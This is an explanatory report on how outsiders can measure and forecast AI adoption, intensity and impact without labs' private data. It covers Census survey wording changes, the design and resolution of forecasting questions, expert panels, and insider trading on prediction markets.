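# Which questions about AI deployment outsiders can answer without the labs' private data

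## What it means to settle a question about AI from outside

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. These companies, or labs, also hold the fullest records of who uses the models, how much and for what. Economists, officials, investors, journalists and voters often want to know how widely people use AI, how much money it makes, how it affects jobs and how carefully the labs run it. Nearly all of them are outsiders, people without access to a lab's internal records. They rely on surveys, company filings, tests of released models and whatever the labs publish, and how much they can learn from these sources depends heavily on the exact question.

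Three questions about AI could appear in the same newspaper article, each with a percentage as its answer: what share of US firms say they use AI, what share of office tasks AI performs, and how much of a lab's own research its unreleased models do.

Anyone can look up what share of American businesses use AI. The Census Bureau asks them every two weeks, and its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports a share of 17 to 20 percent between December 2025 and May 2026.

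Nobody, including the labs, knows what share of office tasks is done with AI. A lab's logs record only the requests people sent to its own models. They leave out what people did with rival models and, more importantly, what they did by hand, without which the share can't be computed. Employers' logs don't provide the figure either. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026), which proposes a way to measure AI use inside a company from its system records, leaves open how to add up use across several tools and warns that one organization's results will not transfer to others without a common baseline. The nearest official data come from a supplement to the Census survey, which *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* uses to describe AI use by firm, business function and worker task. A survey of firms can establish where AI is in use, but it can't count the tasks.

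Nearly everyone who could answer a question about research inside a lab works there, and outsiders get what the lab decides to publish. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude models "lead" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from 1 percent in March, and run none of it fully autonomously, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report. The 26 percent figure is for Claude, not specifically for unreleased models, and outsiders cannot recompute it.

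### What it takes to resolve a question

Resolving a question means settling it by applying a stated rule to evidence that others can check. The person who writes the question has to define a quantity, set a date, name in advance the dataset, document or judge that will decide the answer (the resolution source), and give a rule for turning what the source shows into an answer.

Nobody can settle whether more than a quarter of American business will be using AI by the end of 2027, because the question doesn't say how to measure use. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares surveys from late 2025 that put adoption at 18 percent of firms, 41 percent of workers when counting those who use generative AI at work, and 78 percent of the workforce when counting everyone employed at firms that have adopted AI. These figures don't contradict one another, since they measure different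 things. A workable version of the question would ask whether more than 25 percent of firms will report having used AI in any business function in the past two weeks, according to the first national estimate published from the Census Bureau's survey for the last survey period of 2027.

Even then, the source can change. In November 2025 the Bureau changed its wording from AI used "in producing goods or services" to AI used in any business function. A forecaster who had asked in early 2025 about that December's rate, without saying what to do if the wording changed, would have had to choose between a series that had ended and one that measured something broader. If neither choice is defensible, the sensible course is to annul the question, which means cancelling it because its rule or source cannot yield an answer.

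Rules matter just as much when the source is text. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), which monitors what companies disclose about AI in their annual reports, grades a disclosure as substantive only if it names a specific system or vendor and adds something concrete about how the company uses it. This gives readers the same test to apply, though they may still disagree about a borderline sentence.

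Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus publish questions with resolution rules, collect probabilities from volunteers and score them once the answer is known. Official surveys repeat the same questions at regular intervals with a representative sample of firms or households, so they are well suited to settling questions about AI use. Policy trackers maintain lists of AI laws and government commitments, so someone asking whether a rule has passed can check the entry and the legal text behind it.

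### Where the deciding evidence lies

Some evidence is in the public record, including official statistics, company filings, laws, permits and satellite images. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) tracks spending on AI infrastructure using the purchases of property and equipment that big technology companies report in their quarterly filings with the US securities regulator. Anyone can repeat the exercise, but the result is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something outsiders cannot measure, because the filings combine AI spending with spending on everything else the companies build.

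Other firms hold much more data. A payroll company, for example, has records of how many people its clients employ each month and what those people earn. This third-party data is private, but it doesn't belong to the labs.

Company disclosure covers whatever a lab publishes, by choice or because a law requires it. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied in December with Anthropic's own curve and remarked that labs rarely share this kind of data. A month or two earlier, both curves had been undisclosed lab data, information that only the lab holds and has not published. Publication let outsiders see the numbers the labs already had for past models.

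Much of the information about how labs use AI remains undisclosed. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) suggests that labs report the fraction of software engineering tasks a model can solve in the company's actual codebase, which outsiders cannot test because they don't have access to the codebase. The number of such facts may well grow. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 interviewees clearly addressed whether labs would keep models capable of AI research internal, and half of them expected that they would.

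Much of the private data economists use to study AI and work comes from payroll processors, payment companies and job-posting sites, though people often use "private data" to mean lab data. A lab can't tell from its logs whether a customer has stopped hiring junior staff. To find that out, a researcher needs an agreement with a payroll firm, and a transparency law aimed at labs would not help. Lee (2026) observes in *Predicting AI's Impact on Labor Is a Core Machine Learning Problem* that proprietary datasets can be more frequent and more detailed than government statistics, but that companies collect them for business purposes, and they may be selective, expensive and hard to validate. Readers of the resulting study often can't access the records, so third-party data are an awkward source for settling a question even when they are the best evidence available.

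Some facts are known both inside and outside a lab. For example, the lab and a large customer both know what the customer pays per token, the word fragment labs use to measure and bill their models' work. Soto and colleagues chose not to publish a price series because pricing is largely proprietary and posted rates may not match contract rates.

Disclosure is also selective. *Silent Updates* (2026), which scores how well AI providers document changes to models already in use, points out that outside oversight can rely only on what providers choose to expose. A lab that publishes ten flattering measures and omits an eleventh has disclosed a lot, but outsiders may never learn that the eleventh exists.

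### Why a question stays open

A question can stay open because someone withholds the data, because nobody collects them, or because the data exist but don't identify the cause. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the public record on 62 AI systems, encounters all three problems. It aimed to relate the computing power used to train each system to the system's time horizon, as measured by the evaluation group METR. A system's time horizon is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the system completes half the time.

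Of the 27 closed systems, whose makers keep the model files to themselves, 19 have no estimate of training compute. All 35 open-weight systems, whose files anyone can download, have one. The labs presumably know how much computing power they used, so this gap exists because they withhold the figures. Time horizons exist for only 26 systems, all of them closed. The labs aren't withholding the missing time horizons for open-weight systems, since anyone can download those models and test them, but the record has no such test results. Only seven systems have both numbers. The audit draws a line through those seven points, but the line can't be used to tell whether computing power, algorithms, data or the way METR ran the test produced the improvement. Filling in the other 55 systems would improve the line but leave the cause about as unclear if, as seems likely, labs improve several of these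 things at once.

More disclosure directly solves only the problems caused by labs withholding data, but it can solve those quickly. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026) warns that estimates from public data can considerably overstate the emissions of leading models, because providers keep their latest efficiency gains proprietary and outside estimates lag behind them. The providers could correct this by publishing numbers they already have.

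No lab has a file that would settle the office-task question or show how much AI contributes to economic growth. The national accounts have no line for AI, so Soto and colleagues had to approximate its contribution by choosing categories such as software, data centers and computer equipment and then adjusting for imports. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, find it well documented that AI-assisted scams, fraud and blackmail occur, but systematic data on how common they are remain limited. Somebody has to design the survey or the accounting category before there is anything to disclose. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic's call to "minimize the gap between what frontier labs know and what the public knows". That aim is worthwhile, but the observability gap, the difference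 between the quantities people need to know and those that outsiders can measure, is wider because it includes things the labs don't know either.

Some of the uncollected data concern the labs themselves. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) found that existing data on the automation of AI research are mainly benchmark scores, which measure what a model can do on a test, not what work staff have handed over to it. For outsiders working from public sources, the paper identifies a lab's researcher headcount and its division of computing power as feasible starting points. It also recommends that labs start tracking things like how researchers spend their time, and that third parties build the time-tracking software. Anthropic's 26 percent figure likewise depended on a third party's work, a scale for grading AI's role in research developed by the nonprofit Epoch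 AI. A reporting rule can therefore help with uncollected data too, but only indirectly, by making someone start measuring.

Even direct access to a lab's data may not be enough to settle a question about causation. A METR team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team had some restrictions on its access but reviewed internal performance data, staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, with results from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how they analyzed the benchmarks, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 percent of the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic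 in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the team found most informative. Withheld data is therefore part of the problem for everyone else, but the team had seen that evidence, and much of it still had several plausible interpretations. Lifting the redactions would let more people examine the 80 percent estimate. To determine AI's share more precisely, I would want a further comparison, such as one between similar teams working with and without the tools.

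The same difficulty affects nearly every claim about AI and jobs. Lee notes that firms adopt AI where they expect the highest returns, and that a labor shortage can lead a firm to invest in it. Even a researcher with perfect records of AI use and employment would still have to work out whether AI use was affecting employment or the reverse.

### Adoption, intensity and impact

Adoption is the share of people or firms that use AI at all in a stated period. Intensity of use is how much they use it, measured in hours, tasks, tokens or spending. Impact is how output, wages or jobs differ from what they would have been without that use. People regularly offer evidence of one of these as evidence of another.

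Suppose one partner at an accounting firm had a chatbot draft a letter last week, while engineers at a software firm run AI agents all day. Both firms answer yes to the Census question, and an adoption rate that weights firms equally counts them the same, even though the software firm uses AI far more intensively. The survey doesn't measure impact for either firm, and the software firm might be producing code that sits unread in a review queue. Adoption and intensity also differ among workers. In the survey behind Allen's 41 percent, only 12 percent used generative AI at work daily.

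Even people with good data have trouble inferring AI's impact from how intensively it is used. Claude was writing more than 80 percent of Anthropic's merged code by May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, and in the second quarter of that year the company's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. That doesn't imply eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job, as METR researcher Kwa (2026) points out. Using standard economic models and assuming that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, Kwa estimates that coding agents more than double a researcher's output. Others at METR dispute the modeling. More generally, Soto and colleagues note that a 10 percent improvement on one task may not bring a firm a proportional gain if the bottleneck is elsewhere.

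People also confuse capability with use and impact. An exposure measure scores how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do or is observed doing. Scores based on what AI could do are not evidence about use or impact. Lee separates capability from use because whether people use AI for a task it can do also depends on costs, management, workers' willingness and the quality the job demands.

Which of these quantities matters depends on who is asking. Allen raises the possibility that heavy token use in a few fields, especially software engineering, could justify the investment in data centers. An investor might therefore care little that most firms report no AI use, while a labor ministry could have exact token counts and learn almost nothing about layoffs. Surveys can measure adoption without the labs' help, but detailed records of intensity belong mostly to the labs and the employers who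 pay them. Nobody has a record of impact, because measuring it requires a comparison with what would have happened without AI. It has to be inferred, no matter who shares their data.

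## Writing a question that public evidence can settle

An official planning a training budget might ask, "Will AI agents be widely used at work by 2028?" Agents are AI programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The question is unclear about how much use counts as wide, whether a chatbot is an agent, and whether "by 2028" includes 2028. Rewriting it so that public evidence can settle it takes about half a dozen decisions. Their order matters because each one limits the next. Most of them also mean giving up part of what the official wanted to know.

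### From a wish to a finished question

The writer first has to choose what to measure. Wide use of agents could mean adoption, where many firms use them, or intensity, where they do a large share of the work. Suppose the writer picks adoption among firms because the Census Bureau already measures it. The Bureau's regular question covers AI in general, so the writer can no longer ask about agents specifically or about how much each firm uses AI.

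Some loss of this kind is hard to avoid because many ideas people care about in AI are vague. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool*, Sempere mentions a fellow forecaster who knew of at least five definitions of human-level AI. One remedy is to ask several overlapping questions and read the answers together. Sempere warns that this costs more, can be dull for forecasters and doesn't clarify the vaguest ideas.

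Next, the writer has to find out who publishes the quantity and how often. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI systems write forecasting questions and gave them an example of a question to avoid, which asked whether global AI investment would pass $150 billion according to a report by Gartner, McKinsey or a similar firm. Nobody can be sure that such a report will come out in time or contain that number.

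*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) asked experts about AI investment and tied the question to a recurring series on the statistics site Our World in Data. That made the question answerable but narrower. Our World in Data warns that its figure probably underestimates total AI investment, partly because it may miss spending by publicly traded companies and spending on data centers.

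The question next needs a definition, which the Census wording supplies, and a threshold. The Bureau's estimates for early 2026 already ran as high as 20 percent, so a threshold of 20 percent for late 2027 would be too easy, and 90 percent would be pointless. People can reasonably disagree about whether the figure will reach 30 percent. Using that threshold defines "widely" as 30 percent of firms, though the official may not consider that wide.

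Small slips in a definition can make the answer ambiguous. Manifold's play-money betting market *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027* has bands for 5 to 10 percent and 10 to 15 percent, so a result of exactly 10 percent fits both. Readers can also misunderstand a definition that seemed clear to its author. Murphy and colleagues dropped a question about AI tutoring in schools from their analysis because so many panelists had misread it. The writer should also check whether the answer could change for reasons unrelated to the concern behind the question. For example, if software vendors relabel old features as AI, more firms may report using it without doing anything differently.

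A question also needs a way to resolve as "no". Consider the question of whether any lab will let an unreleased model run a research project unsupervised before 2028. A lab's announcement would settle it as yes, but if every lab stayed quiet, outsiders couldn't tell whether it had happened. Metaculus, the forecasting platform, warns against questions that can realistically end only in yes or annulment, because they create bad incentives for forecasters. Asking whether a lab will publicly report such a project solves the problem, but changes the question from what labs do to what they disclose.

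The fallback source has to measure the same thing as the original. In Allen's comparison, the rate for workers was more than double the rate for firms, so falling back to "a similar survey" could change the answer just by changing who is counted. For the Census question, the safest fallback is another Census survey of firms with the same wording.

The writer also needs a rule for what happens if the series changes or stops. The Bureau has already broadened its AI question once and could do so again. Murphy and colleagues planned for this in a question about FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI. If Epoch AI changes the problems in any way other than adding a harder tier, the organizers will try to commission a test on the April 2025 version.

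LiveCodeBench Pro, another benchmark in the same series of surveys, has programming problems that change over time. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best score on its hard problems would be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Shortly after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent on the problems from the third quarter of 2025. The institute says the question will resolve to at least 33 percent even if models do worse on later sets. This rule is clear, but one unusually easy set could decide the answer.

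The last decision is the date, which has to allow for the delay between the period a figure describes and the day someone can look it up. Murphy and colleagues asked how the number of jobs in certain occupations would change between January 1, 2025, and January 1, 2028. The Bureau of Labor Statistics figures they gave as a baseline describe May of each year, so someone will have to decide which May figure to use for each January.

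They also asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027. These are seven famous mathematics problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each. The answer is no unless there is a credible report from Clay. Clay's prize rules require a two-year wait after publication, so a correct proof from late 2026 could miss the deadline unless Clay acknowledged it early.

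After all these decisions, the official's question might read:

> Will at least 30 percent of US firms report using AI in any business function in the previous two weeks? The answer comes from the Census Bureau's biweekly business survey, using the first national estimate published for the last survey period that ends in 2027. If the Bureau moves the item to another survey of firms and keeps the wording, the organizers use that survey instead. If the Bureau publishes no estimate with this wording for that period, the organizers use its latest earlier estimate with this wording, provided the period it covers ended after June 30, 2027. If no such estimate is available by March 31, 2028 (UTC), the organizers annul the question. Forecasting closes on November 30, 2027.

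From the answer, the official would learn how many US firms use AI at all in a given fortnight, but not how many use agents, how much work the agents do or what is happening in other countries. A second question, about the share of work hours that AI assists, would partly show how intensively AI is used. A third could cover agent use if it were based on a survey with questions specifically about agents, but that survey would probably come from a private publisher, which might drop it before 2028.

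### How often questions fail

Bosse and colleagues at the forecasting company FutureSearch measured how often questions fail even after careful checking. In autumn 2025 their system drafted 14,073 questions from news articles and company revenue forecasts. Other AI agents then checked the drafts for quality, ambiguity and whether anyone could resolve them. Filtering the drafts and removing duplicates left 1,499 questions, with answers due by the end of December.

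An expert forecaster resolved a random sample of 100 questions by hand and concluded that three had to be annulled because the required data wasn't available. A US government shutdown had stopped data collection for one, and the sources allowed by the other two didn't publish the data.

From those three cases, the researchers estimated that 3.9 percent of the questions needed annulment, with a 95 percent interval of 1.1 to 8.4 percent. They began by treating every possible rate as equally likely, which is equivalent to adding one failure and one success to the count, giving (3 + 1)/(100 + 2).

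They compare this with a historical rate of about 8 percent on Metaculus, where people write the questions. The interval just reaches the Metaculus figure, which weakens the comparison. The AI-written questions also had less than three months to go wrong, while Metaculus questions run for varying periods, some for decades. Outside forecasters reviewed 149 of the AI-written questions and rejected 12, about 8 percent, as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

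The annulment rate also depends on how carefully the resolver checks, so a low rate can mean either that the questions were good or that the resolver missed the flawed ones. The team's automated resolver annulled five of the 1,499 questions. In the hand-checked sample, it annulled one of the three that needed annulling and resolved the other two as yes or no. The researchers attribute this to Gemini 3 Pro, the Google model that did most of the resolving, often accepting search snippets without checking whether the question allowed the source.

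Questions were also hard to resolve when the event hadn't happened. A US attack on Greenland would be widely reported, so a lack of news is good evidence that it hasn't occurred. An obscure entry on a sanctions list may not make the news, so the resolver has to search the list itself. Many questions about AI companies are more like the sanctions example. A minor change to a lab's safety policy may get no press coverage, so the question should specify the page where the policy appears and who will save a dated copy.

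### Who declares the answer

Someone still has to read the source and declare the result, and forecasting platforms give that job to different people.

On Metaculus, only administrators can resolve questions, and they follow the written criteria much as they would a contract. They resolve a question as "ambiguous" if nobody can establish what happened, for example because an expected data source has disappeared. They annul a question if the facts are clear but the question didn't cover them. Forecasters get no score in either case. If a named source becomes defunct or inadequate, administrators try to replace it with an equivalent, unless the question rules that out.

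A forecaster who spots a problem with a question can alert the administrators in the comments, and should do so early, because once a question closes the administrators demand stronger evidence for complaints that nobody raised while it was open. They can clarify an open question and correct a mistaken resolution. For the few questions that Metaculus considers most important, a named person or group, called a Resolution Council, has the authority to decide how the question resolves.

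On Manifold, the person who created a market normally resolves it, and moderators can step in when users report a mistake. This arrangement makes it easy to ask about almost anything, but traders depend heavily on the creator's judgment and continued interest.

Polymarket, where people trade with cryptocurrency, lets anyone propose the answer to a question by putting up a bond. The proposal stands if nobody challenges it within the challenge period, usually two hours. A challenger must also put up a bond. If the dispute continues, holders of UMA, the token of the separate system that Polymarket uses to settle markets, vote on the answer. These voters may have their own bets on the outcome.

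Kalshi is an exchange regulated by the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). The terms of each contract name the source used to settle it, and Kalshi determines the outcome. Traders can object to a result and Kalshi can review it, but the exchange makes the final decision.

These differences matter little when the source gives a single clear number. But if the question is worded vaguely, a Metaculus administrator and token holders voting on the same event could resolve it differently.

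### An expert panel with several fallbacks

Murphy and colleagues describe another approach, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs. In the first three surveys, 339 experts answered at least once: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty "superforecasters", people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests, and about 1,400 members of the public also took part. Twenty of the experts work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so not all of them are outsiders. Staff of leading labs were harder to recruit than other experts. They made up 18 percent of the people FRI invited but only 8 percent of those who answered the first survey, and FRI gives their answers extra weight to compensate.

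The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) sends its panel five or six questions roughly once a month and pays experts $2,000 for a full year. The eighth survey closed in May 2026, eleven months after the panel began, so the pace has been a little slower than monthly. FRI also repeats questions to see whether people change their minds. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that 264 experts and superforecasters completed both the first and eighth surveys, which included the same question about AI's impact on society by 2040.

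Most LEAP questions that rely on outside data name a "resolution body" and a fallback. Epoch AI decides the FrontierMath question, for instance, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics decides the one about jobs. If the named body has no credible figure, FRI usually decides with help from at least three experts.

A question can name a respected body that doesn't publish the number it needs. For the share of US electricity that AI uses, LEAP names the US Energy Information Administration, but according to the question's background notes, no official figure exists, so FRI had to produce its own baseline of 1 percent. Two of the annulled questions in Bosse and colleagues' sample failed for the same reason. Experts can still settle LEAP's question, but their answer may be an estimate instead of an official statistic.

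LEAP's question about work hours has a longer chain of fallbacks. It asks what percentage of US work hours generative AI will assist at the end of 2025, 2027 and 2030. The preferred source is a future edition of a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis study, which estimated a range of 1.3 to 5.4 percent from workers' own reports in a national survey. If a new edition gives a range, FRI takes the midpoint.

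If there is no new edition, the question is resolved with a similar study. According to the question's headline, an expert panel appointed by FRI chooses that study, but according to the detailed criteria, FRI itself chooses it and should look for a national survey that measures work hours. If no suitable study exists, the LEAP panel estimates the current figure, and that estimate becomes the answer.

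A revision to the source study has already caused a problem. FRI gave forecasters a baseline of 2 percent for September 2024, taken from an earlier version of the study. A later version estimated 1.6 to 6.6 percent for November 2024, with a midpoint of 4.1. That midpoint is already slightly above the median expert's forecast of 4 percent for the end of 2025. Experts who expected use to double from the baseline could be wrong because of the revision, regardless of how much use actually grew. A better rule would specify which version of the study counts and how forecasters should treat revisions to the baseline.

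For 2030, the median expert forecast was 18 percent, and the middle half of forecasts ranged from 9 to 30 percent. For 2027, LEAP's median expert forecast was 8 percent. Manifold has a market that copies the 2027 question, and its traders gave a 38 percent chance that the answer would fall between 5 and 10 percent and a 21 percent chance that it would fall in the next band up. If the St. Louis study stops, Manifold's resolver and FRI could choose different replacements and resolve the same question differently.

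The fallbacks make annulment unlikely, which helps FRI score its forecasters. Anyone who later cites the result should check which fallback, if any, FRI used, because a new St. Louis estimate would be survey evidence about work, while a panel estimate would mostly be evidence about what experts believe.

### When someone already knows the answer

Another difficulty with questions about a lab's next model or quarterly revenue is that some people may know the answer while others are still betting on it. Sidley's *Prediction Market “Insider Trading” Revisited* (2026), a law firm's note, describes a case that US prosecutors made public in May 2026. They allege that a Google software engineer used confidential search data to bet on Polymarket about which celebrities would top the company's "Year in Search" rankings, and made about $1.2 million. The CFTC filed a civil complaint the same day. The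 engineer's lawyers have asked the court to dismiss the charges, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026). The bets weren't about AI, but an employee who knew a model's launch date could bet on it in the same way.

People outside a company can also have private knowledge about it. Tupikova (2026), in *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients*, reports a case involving an accounting firm, whose staff can see clients' financial records before the public does. A lab's auditors, bankers and large suppliers could have similar access to private information before the lab announces its results.

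Intelligibberish's *Prediction Markets Have an Insider Trading Problem* (2026) reports that the trading-data service Unusual Whales found suspicious betting patterns around the launches of GPT-5 and OpenAI's video generator Sora. Well-timed bets are a reason to investigate, but they don't prove that an insider placed them, because some outsiders will guess correctly from clues such as a new model name in a company's public code.

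Kalshi's rules prohibit trading on material information that isn't public, and Polymarket bans trades that misuse confidential information. Employees who bet on confidential information from work can also face civil and criminal penalties, even if their employer has nothing to do with finance, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *DOJ and CFTC Bring Another Insider Trading Case Involving Prediction Markets* (2026).

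By the first quarter of 2026, Kalshi had opened more insider-trading investigations than in all of 2025, according to BGR's *FBI Claims Google Employee Won Over $1M On Polymarket Bets*. The increase could reflect more cheating, more trading or closer monitoring. Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, argues that transparent trading helps to expose insiders (Stephanie, 2026, *Kalshi CEO says prediction markets can catch insider trading*). Mansour has an obvious interest in that view, but the Google case gives it some support because, according to BGR, the FBI followed the digital record of the bets to a payment account that the engineer had opened with an Italian identity card.

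Insider trading can make a market more informative. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if a lab releases a model by June 30 trades at 40 cents, implying roughly a 40 percent chance. An employee who knows the release is next week buys until the price reaches 85 cents. A journalist who only reads the price now has a much better estimate. But an outsider who sold contracts to the employee at 60 cents loses 40 cents on each one, and public research could not have revealed what the employee knew. The outsider may not get the money back even if the employee is caught.

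The benefit to the journalist may not last either. If outsiders expect to lose to employees, they will stop trading, and the price will reflect less of what outsiders know about everything else. The journalist also can't tell whether a jump to 85 cents came from an employee, a false rumor or one rich and overconfident trader. Even an accurate price isn't evidence that the model came out, so the question still needs a public source to settle it.

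The question-writer can reduce insiders' advantage on questions about company results by closing the market before the quarter ends, when even the finance department doesn't have the final figure. That won't work for release dates, because the lab chooses the date and some of its staff will always know it before the public does.

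## Measuring how many people and firms use AI

The official's training-budget question depends on one Census Bureau survey, and other surveys give very different answers. Goldschlag's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* charts 2025 estimates of the share of US businesses using AI, which range from 9 to 78 percent. *Measuring AI Uptake in the Workplace* (Crane, Green and Soto, 2025) found that earlier surveys put the rate anywhere from 5 to about 40 percent among firms and from 20 to 40 percent among workers. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in who was asked and what they were asked, and some of it can be quantified.

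### The main surveys

The Census survey behind the official's question is the Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The Bureau samples 1.2 million businesses with employees and contacts about 200,000 of them every two weeks, so each business hears from it every 12 weeks. It asks whether the business used AI in the past two weeks and whether it expects to in the next six months. The Bureau publishes the results quickly. For the October 22, 2026 release, businesses answered between October 5 and 18 about the two weeks up to October 4, according to *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026).

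Only about 20,000 businesses answer each round, roughly one in ten. If they were a simple random sample, an estimate of 18 percent would have a margin of error of about half a percentage point. That margin doesn't account for the possibility that businesses that don't reply use AI more or less than those that do. Smaller groups are also harder to measure. According to Goldschlag, 28 percent of the state-level figures are missing because the Bureau withholds results that might reveal confidential information.

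The Bureau's Annual Business Survey is larger, with 300,000 to 850,000 businesses depending on the year, and has room for detailed questions. But it includes AI only in some years, and the results are about two years old when they appear. The 2023 survey covered AI use from 2020 to 2022, and the Bureau released the results in autumn 2024. About 6 percent of firms reported using AI in that period, which was almost entirely before ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

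The government's main monthly survey of workers, the Current Population Survey, has no questions about AI, so the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming run their own, the Real-Time Population Survey. They first asked about generative AI in August 2024, have repeated the survey every quarter, and publish the results in a public tracker (*The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, 2025). The survey gets 5,000 to 6,000 responses. Its questionnaire defines generative AI, gives ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples, and includes the question "Do you use Generative AI for your job?"

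The polling firms Gallup and Pew also ask workers about AI. According to Goldschlag, the share using it at work rose between 2024 and 2025 from 12 to 19 percent in Gallup's polls and from 16 to 21 percent in Pew's. Both 2025 figures are about half the 41 percent in the Real-Time Population Survey that November. Pollsters can add questions quickly, but Goldschlag notes that they use smaller samples than the statistical agencies and tend to disclose less about their methods.

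*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. The American answers come from the Atlanta Fed's monthly Survey of Business Uncertainty, which included questions about AI in November 2025 and got 1,032 responses. Executives could pick from seven categories of technology, including text generation with large language models, robotics and autonomous vehicles.

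Ramp, a company that manages business spending, measures AI adoption from payment records instead of a survey. It counts a customer as an adopter in any month when the customer pays for an AI product or service. *AI adoption in 2026*, an investor's comparison of adoption measures (Benaich, 2026), reports that Ramp's index covers more than 85,000 US businesses. The index misses free tools and anything a customer buys outside Ramp, and it counts subscriptions that nobody uses.

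### The wording change of November 2025

The share of firms reporting AI use jumped when the Census Bureau began asking about use in any business function, not just production. The old question excluded a lot of office use. The Economic Innovation Group points out that a firm using a chatbot to write its advertisements or sort its tax records could truthfully have answered no. The group's figures show the share rising slowly under the old wording, from 4.6 percent at the start of 2024 to 10 percent in September 2025. The share was 17.3 percent in the first survey with the new wording, in November.

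Probably little of that increase is real growth. Under the old wording, the rate had risen by 3.9 percentage points in the year to September 2025, or about a third of a point a month. Two more months at that pace would add less than one point, so the new wording would account for more than six of the seven points.

Suppose someone had asked in summer 2025 whether the Bureau's figure for the end of the year would be above 15 percent. On the old trend it would have been about 11 percent, so a well-informed forecaster would have said no. The published figure was about 18 percent, so that answer would have been wrong even if the forecaster had been right about the economy.

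The two series can't be joined by multiplying the old figures by 1.73, the ratio of 17.3 to 10, because the change affected industries by different proportions. Allen reports that it raised the rate for professional services by 10.6 points, or 47 percent, and the rate for manufacturing by 7.5 points, or 159 percent. Manufacturing therefore went from about 4.7 to 12.2 percent, but multiplying 4.7 by 1.73 gives only 8.1. For professional services, the same method gives 39 percent, compared with 33 in the new survey.

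The new wording also changed the results for the smallest firms. Firms with one to four employees had reported using AI at unusually high rates under the old question, close to those of the largest firms. With the new wording, their rates are similar to those of other small firms and clearly below those of large ones.

An economist at Ramp reports in *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* that a Census economist opposed the change because the Bureau would lose the ability to track growth since 2023. Ramp's economist supported it anyway and rejected the idea that AI use outside production is a weaker kind of use. The new question is closer to what most people mean by a business using AI, but anyone studying the first three years after ChatGPT now has two short series instead of one long one.

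### From 9 percent to 78 percent

The lowest estimate in Goldschlag's chart, 9 percent of firms, is the 2025 average from the old Census question. Changing the question's wording raises the estimate to about 18 percent. The next large increase comes from counting the share of workers whose employers use AI instead of the share of firms that use it.

Most American firms are tiny, but most people work for large ones. The table below combines Allen's figures on firm size with the AI use rates Willison calculated from Census data up to October 4, 2026. The rate for the smallest group is approximate because the Census Bureau splits that group into four.

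| Employees | Share of firms | Share of employment | Firms using AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–49 | 95% | 26.6% | about 23% |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 40.7% |

The same answers give an average of about 23 percent if every firm counts equally, because small firms outnumber large ones, and about 34 percent if each firm counts in proportion to its employees. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, by economists at the Bureau, found a similar gap for late 2025 and early 2026. It put adoption at 18 percent of firms, or 32 percent when weighted by employment, according to The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*.

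The 78 percent at the top of the range is weighted by employment too, although Goldschlag's chart presents it as a share of businesses. The unweighted figure from the same survey is 69.4 percent. Even that isn't a good estimate for all US firms, because the survey was designed to include many large ones. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 38 percent of its respondents but 95 percent of US firms.

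Weighting raises the Census figure from 18 to 32 percent, which is still 46 points below the executive survey's 78 percent. A good part of that gap comes from the definition of AI. If only firms that use large language models to generate text are counted, the executive survey's weighted rate falls to 54 percent. The other 24 points come from firms that reported only other technologies, such as robotics or image processing (for example, a factory camera that spots defective parts).

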